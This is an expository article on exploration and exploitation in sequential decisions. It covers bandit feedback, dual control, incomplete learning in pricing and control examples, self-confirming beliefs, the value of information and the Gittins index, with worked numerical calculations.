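# Active and passive learning in sequential decisions: when a policy's own actions shape the data it learns from

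## How an agent's actions decide what it can learn

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts, observes something, and uses what it observed to choose its next action. Examples include pricing hotel rooms, running a chemical plant, assigning patients to treatments and ranking posts in a feed. The agent may be a person, a company or a program. Often it observes only what followed from the action it took, so its choices determine which facts about the world it collects. Statisticians, control engineers, economists and computer scientists have all studied the consequences, but their terminology differs.

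### The cycle

Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, writes every problem of this kind as a sequence S₀, x₀, W₁, S₁, x₁, W₂ and so on. The state S is everything from the past that the agent needs in order to decide and to model what comes next, x is the action, and W is the information that arrives after it. Part of the state may be physical, such as the charge in a battery. Another part may be a belief state, the numbers that describe a probability distribution over what the agent does not know. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed so far.

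One of Powell's examples is an engineer who tests designs for an electric vehicle in a noisy simulator. The engineer's belief about each design has a mean and a variance, and a simulator run moves the mean towards the result and shrinks the variance. Suppose designs A and B both start with mean 10 and variance 4, the simulator's noise also has variance 4, and a run of A scores 14. The belief about A moves to mean 12 and variance 2. The belief about B stays at 10 and 4. If B is in fact the better design, the engineer will not find out before running B. (Correlated beliefs soften this a little, because a run of A then shifts the belief about B as well.)

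### Would the record have looked different?

An agent's data are action-dependent if different actions would have changed what it observed, with all outside randomness held fixed. Otherwise, the data are exogenous.

A weather forecaster sees the next day's weather whatever the forecast was, and so can learn as much from a bad forecast as from a good one. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Computer scientists call the lender's situation bandit feedback, which Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, defines as feedback in which the agent observes only the reward of the action it took.

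The lender's refusal removes an observation, but an action can also change what an observation contains. Powell describes a trader that uses a battery to buy and sell power and must learn how tomorrow's price depends on the last three. A small trader would see the same prices whatever it did. For a trader big enough to move the market, Powell adds a term to the price equation, a coefficient times the amount bought, so the prices the trader learns from depend partly on its own purchases.

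It helps to apply the test to each recorded quantity separately. Even the small trader's log has a column that depends on the trader's actions, the charge in the battery, but that column is harmless because the trader already knows how charging works. A shop is a harder case, because demand for umbrellas does not depend on how many the owner stocked, but recorded sales can. On a day when the shop sells out, the sales record shows only that demand was at least as large as the stock, so the size of the order limits how much the owner can learn about demand.

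Control theory has a graded version of the test. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) uses nearly the simplest model that shows it, y = θu + e, where u is the controller's input, θ is an unknown number, e is noise with variance 1, and y is the measurement. If the controller's belief about θ has variance P before the input, it has variance P/(1 + Pu²) afterwards. Starting from P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The input also determines the immediate cost, which is why its effect is called "dual". This model does not meet the classical condition of "no dual effect", which holds when the distribution of the estimation error does not depend on past inputs.

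Even when an agent's actions affect the data it learns from, experimenting may still not be worthwhile. Certainty equivalence means acting at each step as if the current estimate were the truth. Wang and colleagues show that when acting this way also minimises the immediate cost, it is the best choice at a given step as long as the expected future cost is the same whatever input the agent chooses.

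### Exploration, exploitation and regret

The standard vocabulary is easiest to learn from a two-coin problem in Robbins (1952), *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. A player has n tosses and two coins whose biases are unknown. The player chooses a coin for each toss and earns a dollar for every head.

- Exploitation is acting on what the agent already believes best: tossing the coin that has come up heads more often.
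- Exploration is acting to gain information: tossing the other coin in case its early tails were bad luck.
- Regret is the reward lost, in total, against an agent that knew the best action from the start. If the better coin lands heads 60% of the time and the player collects 560 heads in 1,000 tosses, the regret is about 40 dollars.
- On-policy data come from the policy that the designer is now training, such as the tosses that today's rule for choosing coins has produced.
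- Off-policy data come from any other policy, such as last month's tosses under an older rule.

The most important property of regret is how fast it grows. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the agent's average loss per round stays constant, but if it grows more slowly, that average shrinks towards zero. Zhu gives the usual benchmark as regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds bring only twice the regret.

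Researchers studied this problem before its current vocabulary existed. In 1933 William R. Thompson considered two rival medical treatments and proposed giving the one that looks better to a share of patients that grows with the evidence for it, instead of splitting patients evenly up to some cut-off and then dropping one treatment. Robbins complained that statisticians had studied only experiments whose size and composition were fixed beforehand, partly because people consulted them, if at all, after the experiment was over. He then compared rules for choosing which of the coins to toss. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose up to 50 cents per toss. A player who stays with a coin after a head and switches after a tail loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run. A third rule is to toss the coin with the better average so far, but also to toss each coin on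 a fixed schedule of ever rarer occasions. Its loss per toss goes to zero. A 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir of Robbins lists sequential experimentation among the research areas he created between 1951 and 1956. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum, working separately in control theory, named the problem "dual control" in 1960.

Robbins's player has to toss a coin to learn about it, but an agent with exogenous data may not have to try an action to learn about it. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) work out when this is so in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*. Their typical agent manages an inventory. It observes each day's demand, which its orders do not influence. It knows exactly how stock and profit follow from an order and a demand, but it doesn't know the demand process. At the end of the day it can therefore compute what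 every other order would have earned, so it learns about all policies from one day's demand.

In the simplest case, with no stock carried over, the agent picks whichever action would have done best on average so far and never explores. Its expected regret after K rounds is at most 2σ√((K − 1) log A), where A is the number of actions and σ measures the noise. In a simulation with five internal states, five outside states and three actions, run for 250 episodes, a greedy planner of this kind had lower regret than a variant that added optimism about whatever it had seen little of. The simulated problems were small and built to meet the assumptions, so the regret bound is stronger evidence than the simulation.

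These assumptions matter, because Liang and colleagues prove that for every purely greedy algorithm there is some problem with an unknown reward function or unknown dynamics on which regret grows in proportion to time. This is a worst-case result, and greedy policies may do well on many other problems. Still, outside randomness alone is not enough, because the agent must also know what its other actions would have led to, and the lender does not.

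### Three kinds of learner

People often confuse a property of the problem, whether the data depend on the agent's actions, with a property of the policy, how the agent handles that dependence. In a lecture, *From Multiarmed Bandits to Stochastic Optimization* (2018), Powell objects to calling something a bandit problem whenever a policy has to balance exploration against exploitation, because that defines a problem by the method used to solve it. His own definition requires only that the problem involve learning and that the agent have "direct or indirect control over the information that is collected".

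The large battery trader needs to know how far its own purchases move the price. An analyst who has never traded could estimate this from another firm's trading log. This is offline learning, which uses a fixed record made by other agents or earlier policies and involves no new interaction.

A trader could instead make whichever trade looks most profitable each day and re-estimate the price equation every evening. This is passive learning, because the trader learns from its own actions only as a by-product. Certainty equivalence is the standard case. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives the certainty-equivalent rule for a simple system in which a controller pushes a quantity x towards zero without knowing how strongly its input acts. The input is −aμx/(U + μ²), where a is a known constant, U is the penalty on control effort and μ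 is the current estimate of the unknown strength. The formula does not include the variance of that estimate, so two controllers with the same x and μ act identically even if one is nearly certain of μ and the other is guessing.

The trader could also buy more or less than looks best on some days, because a wider spread of prices makes the coefficients easier to estimate. This is active learning, which means choosing actions partly for the information they will bring. The trader gives up some profit today in the hope of better trades later.

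The literature uses "passive" for both the offline learner and the by-product learner. Klenske and Hennig use the by-product sense when they call the learning of certainty-equivalent controllers "purely passive". *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses "passive agent" for one that never interacts with the environment and trains on another agent's stored experience. It calls that other agent "active" only because it collects data with its own policy, so an "active" agent could be a passive learner in Klenske and Hennig's sense. Similarly, Powell uses "active learning" both for decisions that influence what the agent observes and for decisions made partly in order to learn.

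From here on, "passive learning" means learning as a by-product of actions chosen for other reasons, and "offline learning" means learning from a fixed record. A passive learner that overrates an action will take it, get a worse result than it expected and lower its estimate. If it underrates an action, it may never take it and so never correct the estimate. An offline learner can't correct either error this way because it can't try the action.

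### Other meanings of the same words

In most of machine learning, "active learning" means buying labels for a classifier. In Zhu's account, a passive learner receives a random sample of labelled examples, while an active learner starts with unlabelled ones and chooses which to have labelled. With noise-free labels, placing a cut-off on a line to within an error of 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand labels by random sampling and about ten by binary search. Savings this large typically appear only for simple classifiers and favourable noise. The label-buyer loses only the fee for each query, whereas the trader's experiments are themselves trades and can lose money.

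In robotics, *RECALL* (2026) uses "passive" and "active" in a similar sense. It compares fine-tuning a robot's control model on demonstrations collected from the starting states of tasks ("passive") with fine-tuning it on demonstrations collected from states in which the model is highly uncertain ("active"). With the same amount of data, active collection led to better performance.

Textbooks usually use "passive reinforcement learning" in a different sense, to mean estimating how much reward a fixed policy earns without trying to improve it. The agent acts but doesn't choose its actions. "Offline" also has a second meaning. Powell's lecture uses "offline learning" for experiments in which only the final design counts, and "online learning" for those in which every trial's reward counts.

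### What to decide, and in what order

The questions below are in roughly the order that someone building a system faces them. Someone judging a finished system can also use them, by checking its logs and asking its designers.

1. Which of the quantities that the agent must learn about depend on its actions? If none do, and the agent knows what its other actions would have led to, passive learning is enough and most of the remaining questions fall away.
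2. Could the policy settle on a wrong belief and then stop producing the data that would correct it?
3. What would an experiment be worth, set against the reward it gives up, and which rule should decide when to explore?
4. Can an existing record replace some of the experiments? That turns on its coverage, meaning how well it represents the states and actions that the new policy will meet.
5. How will anyone estimate effects afterwards? The system should log the propensity of each action, the probability with which the policy chose it, at the moment of choice. Reconstructing it later is often impossible.
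6. What damage could exploration do, and which actions must the policy never try?
7. Once the system is running, do its decisions change the data on which its operators next train it, and does it gain anything by steering what it learns?

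## Checking whether learning will stop before the truth is found

A passive learner that underrates an action may never try it and so never discover the mistake. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a standard example, which can be described with coins. A player tosses each of two coins once, then always tosses the one with the higher share of heads so far. If the better coin lands tails on its first toss and the other lands heads, the player never goes back to the better coin, because its share stays at zero and the other's stays above zero. With coins that land heads 60% and 50% of the time, this happens in one game in five.

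This is incomplete learning, in which beliefs or estimates settle for good without identifying the truth. The coins are an extreme case, because tossing one reveals nothing about the other. A shop that tries one price usually learns something about demand at nearby prices too. Ordinary business therefore sometimes supplies enough data, but whether it does in a given case needs checking.

### A seller who stops learning

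*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price to one customer at a time and sees only whether the customer buys. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p on the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the flat one. Prices must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The product costs nothing to supply, so expected profit is the price times the probability of a sale.

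If the steep curve is true, the best price is 0.78 and earns 0.544 per customer. If the flat curve is true, the best price is 1.33 and earns 0.533. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. A sale or refusal at that price therefore gives no evidence about which curve is true.

Let q be the probability that the seller gives to the flat curve. A myopic policy maximises the next customer's expected profit, q·p(0.8 − 0.3p) + (1 − q)·p(1.4 − 0.9p), which leads to the price

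p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q).

This price rises from 0.78 at q = 0 to 1.33 at q = 1, and it equals 1 exactly when q = 2/3. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing, keeps the same belief and charges 1 again.

Few sellers will start with a belief of exactly 2/3, but many end up there. A seller who starts at q = 1/2 charges 0.917. A sale lowers q to 0.477 and a refusal raises it to 0.528. At q = 0.6 the price is 0.963, and the next belief is either 0.590 or 0.611. As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the steps get smaller. Harrison and colleagues prove that with two linear curves the belief never crosses 2/3 from either side.

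Because of that barrier, a short calculation gives the chance of getting stuck. A Bayesian's belief is a martingale, which means that the average of the next belief, weighted by the seller's own probabilities of a sale and a refusal, equals the current belief. (At q = 1/2 the seller puts the probability of a sale at 0.55, and 0.55 × 0.477 + 0.45 × 0.528 = 0.5.) The average of the belief on which the seller finally settles also equals the current belief.

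A seller who starts below 2/3 can settle only on 0 or on 2/3, since at any belief in between the price is informative and the belief keeps moving. If the flat curve is true, q can't settle on 0, because Bayes' rule does not drive the probability of the truth to zero. It therefore settles on 2/3 with certainty. If the steep curve is true, it settles on 2/3 with some probability s. From an even prior, the martingale property gives

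1/2 = (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × s × 2/3),

so s = 1/2. The seller gets stuck half the time if the steep curve is true and every time if the flat curve is true. A seller who starts above 2/3 faces the mirror image and never learns that the steep curve is true.

A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer, which is 8.2% below the best possible profit under the steep curve and 6.25% below it under the flat one. Averaged over the two curves, the loss per customer is (1/2 × 1/2 × 0.082) + (1/2 × 1 × 0.0625), or about 0.052 of the ideal profit from one customer. Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 sales sequences and found a total loss, in the same unit, of 14.5 after 250 customers and 27.4 after 500. The increase of 12.9 matches the calculated loss for 250 customers.

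They then tested two repairs. One forbids every price within a set distance of 1. With a distance of 0.05, the total loss levelled off near 40, and with a distance of 0.2, it levelled off near 7. The other uses the myopic price until the belief comes within a set distance of 2/3, and then charges a fixed test price. In their simulations, the best version used a distance of 0.3 and a test price of 0.5, and lost 4.1 over 2,000 customers. At 0.052 per customer, the unrepaired policy would have lost about 105.

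The settings that worked best combined a wide band with a test price that distinguishes the two curves well. A band extending 0.3 on either side of 2/3 includes the even prior, so this seller begins by experimenting. At the test price of 0.5, the chance of a sale is 95% on the steep curve and 65% on the flat one, so a single refusal multiplies the odds that the flat curve is the true one by seven.

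Harrison and colleagues prove that both repairs keep the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. But both require the seller to know where the uninformative price is, which is easy with two possible demand curves and harder with many. They see no obvious way to extend the ban on prices to broader uncertainty. They suggest extending the test price by experimenting whenever learning slows down.

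### The same failure in control problems

More often, an agent has to estimate a number that could take any value. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, recount that Anderson and Taylor conjectured in 1976, based on simulations, that certainty equivalence would find the true value on its own in a simple control problem. Lai and Robbins refuted the conjecture in 1982 with an example in which the controller's inputs go to the edge of the allowed range.

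Keskin and Zeevi show that the edge isn't the cause, using a system with no limits on the input. The measurement is y = θx + e, where x is the input, the true θ is 2.5 and the noise e has a standard deviation of 3. The controller starts with an input of 1, then repeatedly estimates θ by least squares and sets the next input to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate is 1, the controller sets the input to 0 and measures only noise, so the estimate stays at 1.

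One moderately unlucky measurement can bring the estimate close to 1. If the first noise term is −1.4, less than half a standard deviation from zero, the first estimate is 1.1 and the next input is 0.1. A measurement at that input carries a hundredth as much information as the first, so it does little to correct the estimate. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, 20% ended with the estimate at 1. When Keskin and Zeevi extended the runs to 30,000 periods, the same 20% were still at 1.

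After t periods the estimate equals θ + M/J, where θ is the true value, M is the sum of each input times its noise, and J is the sum of the squared inputs, which measures the information collected so far. Because J never decreases, either it grows without limit and the estimate converges to θ, or it levels off and the estimate converges to 1. Keskin and Zeevi prove that J levels off with positive probability for every true value other than 1, and they extend the result to a family of nonlinear systems.

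One might hope that a changing world would shake the controller loose. They tested this by letting θ move over time.

| How the true θ moves | Runs that ended at the wrong value, 1 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5 | 20% |
| Cycles between 2.5 and 4.5 | 20% |
| Follows a random walk | about 45% |
| Rises slowly away from 1, as 1 + √(8 log(t + 1)) | under 4% |

Variation in the inputs prevents learning from stopping too early. Variation in θ mostly doesn't help, because when the controller's input is close to 0, the data contain almost no information about θ or how it changes. Steady movement of θ away from 1 does help, because the controller's inputs grow as it follows θ upwards, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise.

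Keskin and Zeevi also propose limiting the controller's memory, a remedy that doesn't require deliberate experiments. The controller holds one input for a whole window of periods, estimates θ from that window alone, and then picks the next input. It uses longer windows for weaker inputs so that every window contains enough information. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value when θ is constant, and in their simulation more than 95% of runs came within 5% of that value.

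The theorem is better evidence than the simulation here, because the two simulated controllers differ in more than memory. The limited-memory controller spent its first 200 periods at an input of 1 before making any estimate, whereas the original controller had a single measurement. Averaging 200 measurements is enough to put the trap about seven standard errors away. Limiting memory can also take a very long time to work. With the simulation's settings, a controller that did reach an input of 0.1 would have to hold it for more than 300,000 periods.

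With two unknowns, the input at which learning can stop is no longer fixed. Suppose y = α + βx + e and the controller knows neither α nor β. An input equal to the average of all past inputs then leaves the least-squares estimate of the slope β unchanged, and that average depends on the history. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, the best input was 1.1, and different runs settled on different wrong values. This matters in practice because a firm that fits a straight line to its sales data has these same two unknowns.

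### Why a far-sighted agent may also stop

All of these agents ignore the value of later learning. An agent that takes it into account can still stop learning too early if it discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight. Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a seller with a finite list of prices: under the optimal policy, the seller has a positive probability of never identifying the best one. McLennan showed in 1984, using two linear demand curves like those above, that this can also happen when the seller can choose any price in a range. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) treats the general problem and finds that beliefs converge under broad conditions, but that complete learning is optimal in some problems and not in others.

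The pricing example shows how this can be rational. At a belief of 2/3, moving the price a distance h away from 1 lowers expected profit by 0.5h². The variance of the seller's next belief, a rough measure of how much the seller learns, is about 0.07h². Shrinking h reduces the lost profit and the learning in the same proportion, so a seller who cares little about the future can't make an experiment worthwhile by making it smaller.

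Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extend the result to any finite number of possible truths. They call a belief critical if the policy's choice at that belief is uninformative, and they show that a critical belief can attract nearby beliefs even without a barrier. Suppose each observation either halves the distance to the critical belief or multiplies it by 1.5, with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, as the martingale property requires. But one step of each kind leaves only 0.75 of the original distance, so over many steps the distance shrinks towards zero. Their general condition for attraction is that the expected logarithm of this multiplier is negative. If it is positive, the belief has no chance of converging to the critical one.

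They prove that such traps remain under the optimal policy when the discount factor, the weight on the next period's reward, is small enough. But in McLennan's example, when the discount factor is large, the optimal price has to jump from one side of the uninformative price to the other, because the seller would learn too little from prices close to it.

Incomplete learning doesn't by itself prove that a policy is badly designed. A shop running a two-week promotion may be right to leave a question unanswered, but a lender that will use the same scoring rule for ten years probably isn't.

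### Beliefs that confirm themselves

An agent that has stopped learning usually sees no sign of error, because the results match its predictions. For example, the stuck seller expects half of all customers to buy at a price of 1, and half do.

Economists call such a belief self-confirming. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) define the idea by two conditions: the agent's action is the best one for the next period given its belief, and the belief gives weight only to models that correctly predict what the agent observes when it takes that action. These models may be wrong about every other action. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that experiments optimally but isn't infinitely patient always ends up meeting both conditions. The belief it ends up with is sometimes also true.

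Battigalli and colleagues give the example of an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportions. A bettor picks a colour, wins one euro if a ball of that colour comes out, and learns only whether the bet won. If half the balls are green, betting on green would win half the time, but a bettor who always picks black wins a third of the time, as expected, and learns nothing about green. They call such familiar actions "certainty traps" and argue that aversion to unknown odds makes the traps more likely, because it gives people an extra reason to stay with black instead of experimenting.

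The agent may also have left the true model off its list of possible models. Easley and Kiefer require the agent to give the true model some probability from the start. Battigalli and colleagues require only that at least one of the agent's models match the truth in everything the agent observes under its own strategy. An agent can meet this weaker condition without having the true model on its list, and its belief will then look just as well supported as if the true model were there.

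Suppose that demand in the pricing example is actually 0.65 − 0.15p, a curve that the seller never considered. This curve also gives a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1, so the stuck seller sees nothing unexpected. A price of 1.5 would earn 0.64 per customer instead of 0.5. The two repairs would help only partly. They would lead the seller to the flat curve and a price of 1.33, where 45% of customers would buy although the flat curve predicts 40%. Bayes' rule only moves weight between the two curves on the list, so the seller would grow more certain of a curve that is wrong. Comparing predicted with actual sales would expose the error.

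### When passive learning is enough

Passive learning is risky when an agent knows nothing about each customer or case before it acts. Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy policy, one that always exploits, fails on almost all instances of several standard problems, including those in which reward is a linear or polynomial function of the action. A policy fails in this sense if, after one initial trial of each action, it has a positive chance, possibly a tiny one, of staying on a wrong action forever. The greedy policy succeeds on problems with particular features, some of which a designer can check for.

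A policy may skip over the uninformative action. Harrison and colleagues also tried two S-shaped (logit) demand curves, for which the uninformative price was 0.95. As the seller's belief in the second curve passed 0.54, the myopic price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12, because expected profit had two separate peaks and the higher one changed. The seller therefore never charged a price near 0.95. Its belief converged to the truth exponentially fast, and its total loss levelled off at roughly the profit from 3.8 customers. Nobody designed this policy to explore, and it differed from the policy that got stuck only in the shape of the demand curves.

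Variation among the people a policy serves can also replace deliberate exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers a doctor who sees a list of facts about each patient before choosing between two treatments. The expected reward of each treatment is a weighted sum of those facts, with unknown weights. A greedy doctor gives each patient the treatment with the higher estimated reward, which divides the patients into two groups. If the patients within each group still differ enough, both treatments keep producing useful data.

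Their condition, covariate diversity, requires the patients on each side of every possible division to vary in every direction. For every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ·1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] must be at least some λ₀ > 0. The indicator 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) selects the patients on one side of the division, and the eigenvalue measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. Under this condition and some milder ones, the greedy policy's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, which is the best achievable rate.

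The condition fails if X includes a constant term, as most regressions do, because a division can then put every patient on the same side. Early bad luck can make one treatment look worse for everybody, after which nobody receives it. The guarantee also covers only two treatments. For more than two, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy policy succeeds with some probability.

Other work reaches similar conclusions from different assumptions. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts (the facts the agent sees before acting), then add a little random noise to each one. With that noise, the greedy policy's average regret shrinks towards zero, though the bounds get worse as the noise gets smaller. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves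 that under similar conditions the greedy policy comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible average regret. Bastani and colleagues also report that, in a test by Bietti and others, the greedy policy beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

The customers for whom a given action is best must differ from one another. Goldenshluger and Zeevi show this in *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, using two types of customer and two actions, each best for a different type. Even an agent that always chose correctly would try each action on only one type, so it could not separate the action's general effect from its effect on that type. Here, no policy can guarantee that its expected number of wrong choices grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of customers, the same rate as when the agent can't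 tell customers apart.

In engineering, certainty equivalence may need only a little noise in the inputs. The standard problem is linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the inputs, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Without noise in the inputs, certainty equivalence can fail here. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) describes a system with two inputs, each of which the greedy controller uses in proportion to its estimated effect. If the estimate for one input starts at zero, the controller never uses that input and never learns what it does.

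Adding random noise to the inputs fixes this with a modest increase in regret. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that once the estimation error is small enough, the regret per period is proportional to the square of that error. Suppose the added noise has variance v over T periods. The noise itself adds about vT to regret. It also reduces the squared estimation error to about 1/(vT), so acting on the estimates for T periods adds about 1/v. The sum, vT + 1/v, is smallest when v = 1/√T, so regret grows roughly as the square root of T.

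Strictly speaking, this is active learning, since the noise is there to produce information. The method also needs a reasonable starting model. Mania and colleagues point out that guaranteeing stability requires much more accurate estimates with the certainty-equivalent controller than with a more cautious design.

### A checklist

1. Find the uninformative actions. List the models or parameter values that remain possible, and look for actions whose results they all predict equally well. Loertscher and McLennan argue that exact agreement is typical only when each result is a yes or a no, so recording how much a customer bought, instead of just whether, may remove the problem. They also warn about long-standing defaults. If a regulated price has been in force for years, the only models left are those that fit sales at that price, so charging it again reveals almost nothing.

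2. Ask whether the policy can choose one of them. For a policy that acts on the single best-fitting model, Slivkins and colleagues offer an exact test when the lists of models and actions are finite. A decoy is a false model that recommends an inferior action and predicts that action's reward correctly. The greedy policy can get stuck if the list contains a decoy, and otherwise its average regret shrinks to zero. A policy that averages over models needs a separate check at every belief it could hold. The seller above got stuck because it averaged. Acting on the better-fitting curve would have meant charging only 0.78 or 1.33, and sales at either price tell the curves apart. Adding the curve 1.0 − 0.5p to the list would endanger that simpler seller too, because this curve recommends a price of 1 and is right about what happens there.

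3. Ask whether the policy can settle there. Pick a true model, simulate the policy from many starting points, and count the runs that end on a wrong action. Repeat this for other true models, including some that the agent doesn't consider. An average over runs can hide the problem, since 80% of Keskin and Zeevi's runs found the truth.

4. If the policy can settle on an uninformative action, decide whether that is acceptable, given how long the system will run. If it isn't, keep the policy away from that action or make it experiment when it comes close.

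5. Once the system is running, track how much information each action's data contain, and compare predictions with results. Bastani and colleagues build a check of this kind into an algorithm called Greedy-First. It exploits by default, tests whether the estimates for each action are improving as fast as they should, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they are not. A total like Keskin and Zeevi's J that has stopped growing is a warning, even if the estimate looks stable, because a stuck estimate looks stable too.

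## Working out what an experiment is worth

Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.60 per period. An untried option gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The untried option's expected reward is then 0.50, so a myopic agent never tries it.

One trial costs 0.10 on average. By Bayes' rule, the expected payment after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so a success on the first trial raises it from 1/2 to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. If the trial fails, the agent returns to the known option and earns the same in later periods as it would have without the trial. If it succeeds, the agent expects to gain 2/3 − 0.60 ≈ 0.067 in each later period.

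If the agent must commit after the trial, each later period adds 1/2 × 0.067 = 0.033 to the trial's value. Three later periods exactly offset the 0.10.

An agent that may switch back after a later failure does better. Say the trial has succeeded and three periods remain:

- In the first, the agent gains 0.067 on average.
- With probability 2/3 that period is also a success. The estimate is then 3/4, and the second period gains 0.15. Otherwise the agent switches back.
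- In the third, the gain is 0.20 after another success, which has probability 3/4. After a failure the estimate is 3/5, the same as the known option, so the gain is zero. The average is 0.15.

If the first trial succeeds, the total later gain is 0.067 + 2/3 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.267. The trial succeeds half the time, so its expected later gain is 0.133. Subtracting the 0.10 lost on the trial itself leaves a net gain of 0.033. With only two later periods, the total after a success is 0.067 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.167. The expected later gain is then 0.083, which leaves a net loss of 0.017.

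*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the return an optimal agent expects from its present situation given what it has learned, minus the return it would expect there under its initial beliefs. With three periods left, a success in the trial is worth 0.267 by this definition and a failure is worth nothing. Before the trial, the agent expects the average of these, 0.133. Information that can't improve any later choice has no value, however surprising it is. The paper's example is watching television, which may tell an agent a great deal without helping it earn more. Searching part of a maze and finding it empty does have value, because it leaves less of the maze to search.

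The answer depends heavily on the prior. An agent that had already seen nine successes and nine failures would also expect a success rate of 0.50, but one more success would raise that only to 0.524, so a single trial followed by a commitment could never be worthwhile.

### Making the belief part of the state

The calculation above worked backwards from the last period and kept track of two numbers, s and f, which determine the agent's belief. Once the belief is part of the state, learning is one more thing that an action changes, like the charge in a battery. With n periods left and m = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), the best achievable total is

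Vₙ(s, f) = max{0.60 + Vₙ₋₁(s, f), m + m·Vₙ₋₁(s + 1, f) + (1 − m)·Vₙ₋₁(s, f + 1)}.

The first entry is the known option, which leaves the belief alone. The second is the untried option, which changes it. This is a Bellman equation over beliefs. In general form, the value of a physical state x and a belief b is

V(x, b) = max over actions of E[reward + V(x′, b′)],

where x′ and b′ are the state and belief that follow. The equation needs no separate bonus for exploration. A policy that solves it experiments whenever experimenting raises expected reward under the prior, which is also why an optimal policy can stop learning before it has found the truth.

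Calculating an experiment's worth exactly is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. One untried option has 5,151 possible records of up to 100 trials. With ten untried options, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records after 100 trials. The calculation is harder still when the unknown quantities are continuous. Even for the one-parameter model y = θu + e, where the belief is only a mean and a variance, Wang and colleagues note that the Bellman equation generally has no closed-form solution. A Gaussian belief about six unknown numbers has 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, so a table with ten values of each would need 10²⁷ entries. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, wrote that the equations solve the problem in theory, but that in practice "the problem only begins with these equations". *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and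 Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) still describes the exact calculation as tractable only for relatively small problems.

### The Gittins index

The main exception is when an agent picks one option at a time, the options are independent, and only the chosen one changes. John Gittins showed that the agent can then compute a number for each option separately and always take the option with the highest number. In the ten-option example, ten tables of a few thousand entries each replace one table of more than 10²¹ entries. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats an anecdote in which an eminent statistician, told that the problem had been solved, replied that it was not the kind that could be.

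The index of an uncertain option is the sure payment at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment now and trying the option first, with the right to take the payment later. For the untried option above, the index is 0.556 with one later period, 0.591 with two and 0.616 with three, so trying it first is better than taking a sure 0.60 only if at least three periods follow. With no end date and a discount factor of 0.9, the index is about 0.70, well above the option's expected payment of 0.50.

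In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has opened a box containing 10 and can open more before choosing one box's contents to keep. Box 1 costs 1 to open and contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 also costs 1 and contains 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing. Opening only box 1 gains 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average, and opening only box 2 gains 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore opens box 1 first, then box 2 if box 1 is empty. This averages 11.3 after costs, compared with 11.4 for opening box 2 first and then box 1 if box 2 is empty.

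The index correctly ranks box 2 first. Box 1's index is the number g at which 1/2 × (14 − g) equals the opening cost of 1, which is 12. For box 2, 1/5 × (18 − g) = 1 gives 13. A rare large prize is worth checking first because the agent can still open the other boxes if it isn't there. The one-step rule does only 0.1 worse in this example, but Scully and Terenin cite others in which it does arbitrarily worse.

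The proof of optimality fails if the result for one option gives information about another, as sales at one price do about demand at nearby prices. It also fails if the agent may take a box without opening it, or if there is a fixed deadline, because trying one option then reduces the time left for every option. Scully and Terenin argue that the index often remains a good rule in such cases, but it no longer gives the exact value of an experiment.

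### Accidental and planned learning

In control problems, the same few unknown numbers usually determine the effect of every input, so the options are related and the index does not apply. Feldbaum's dual control is the full Bellman calculation for such a system.

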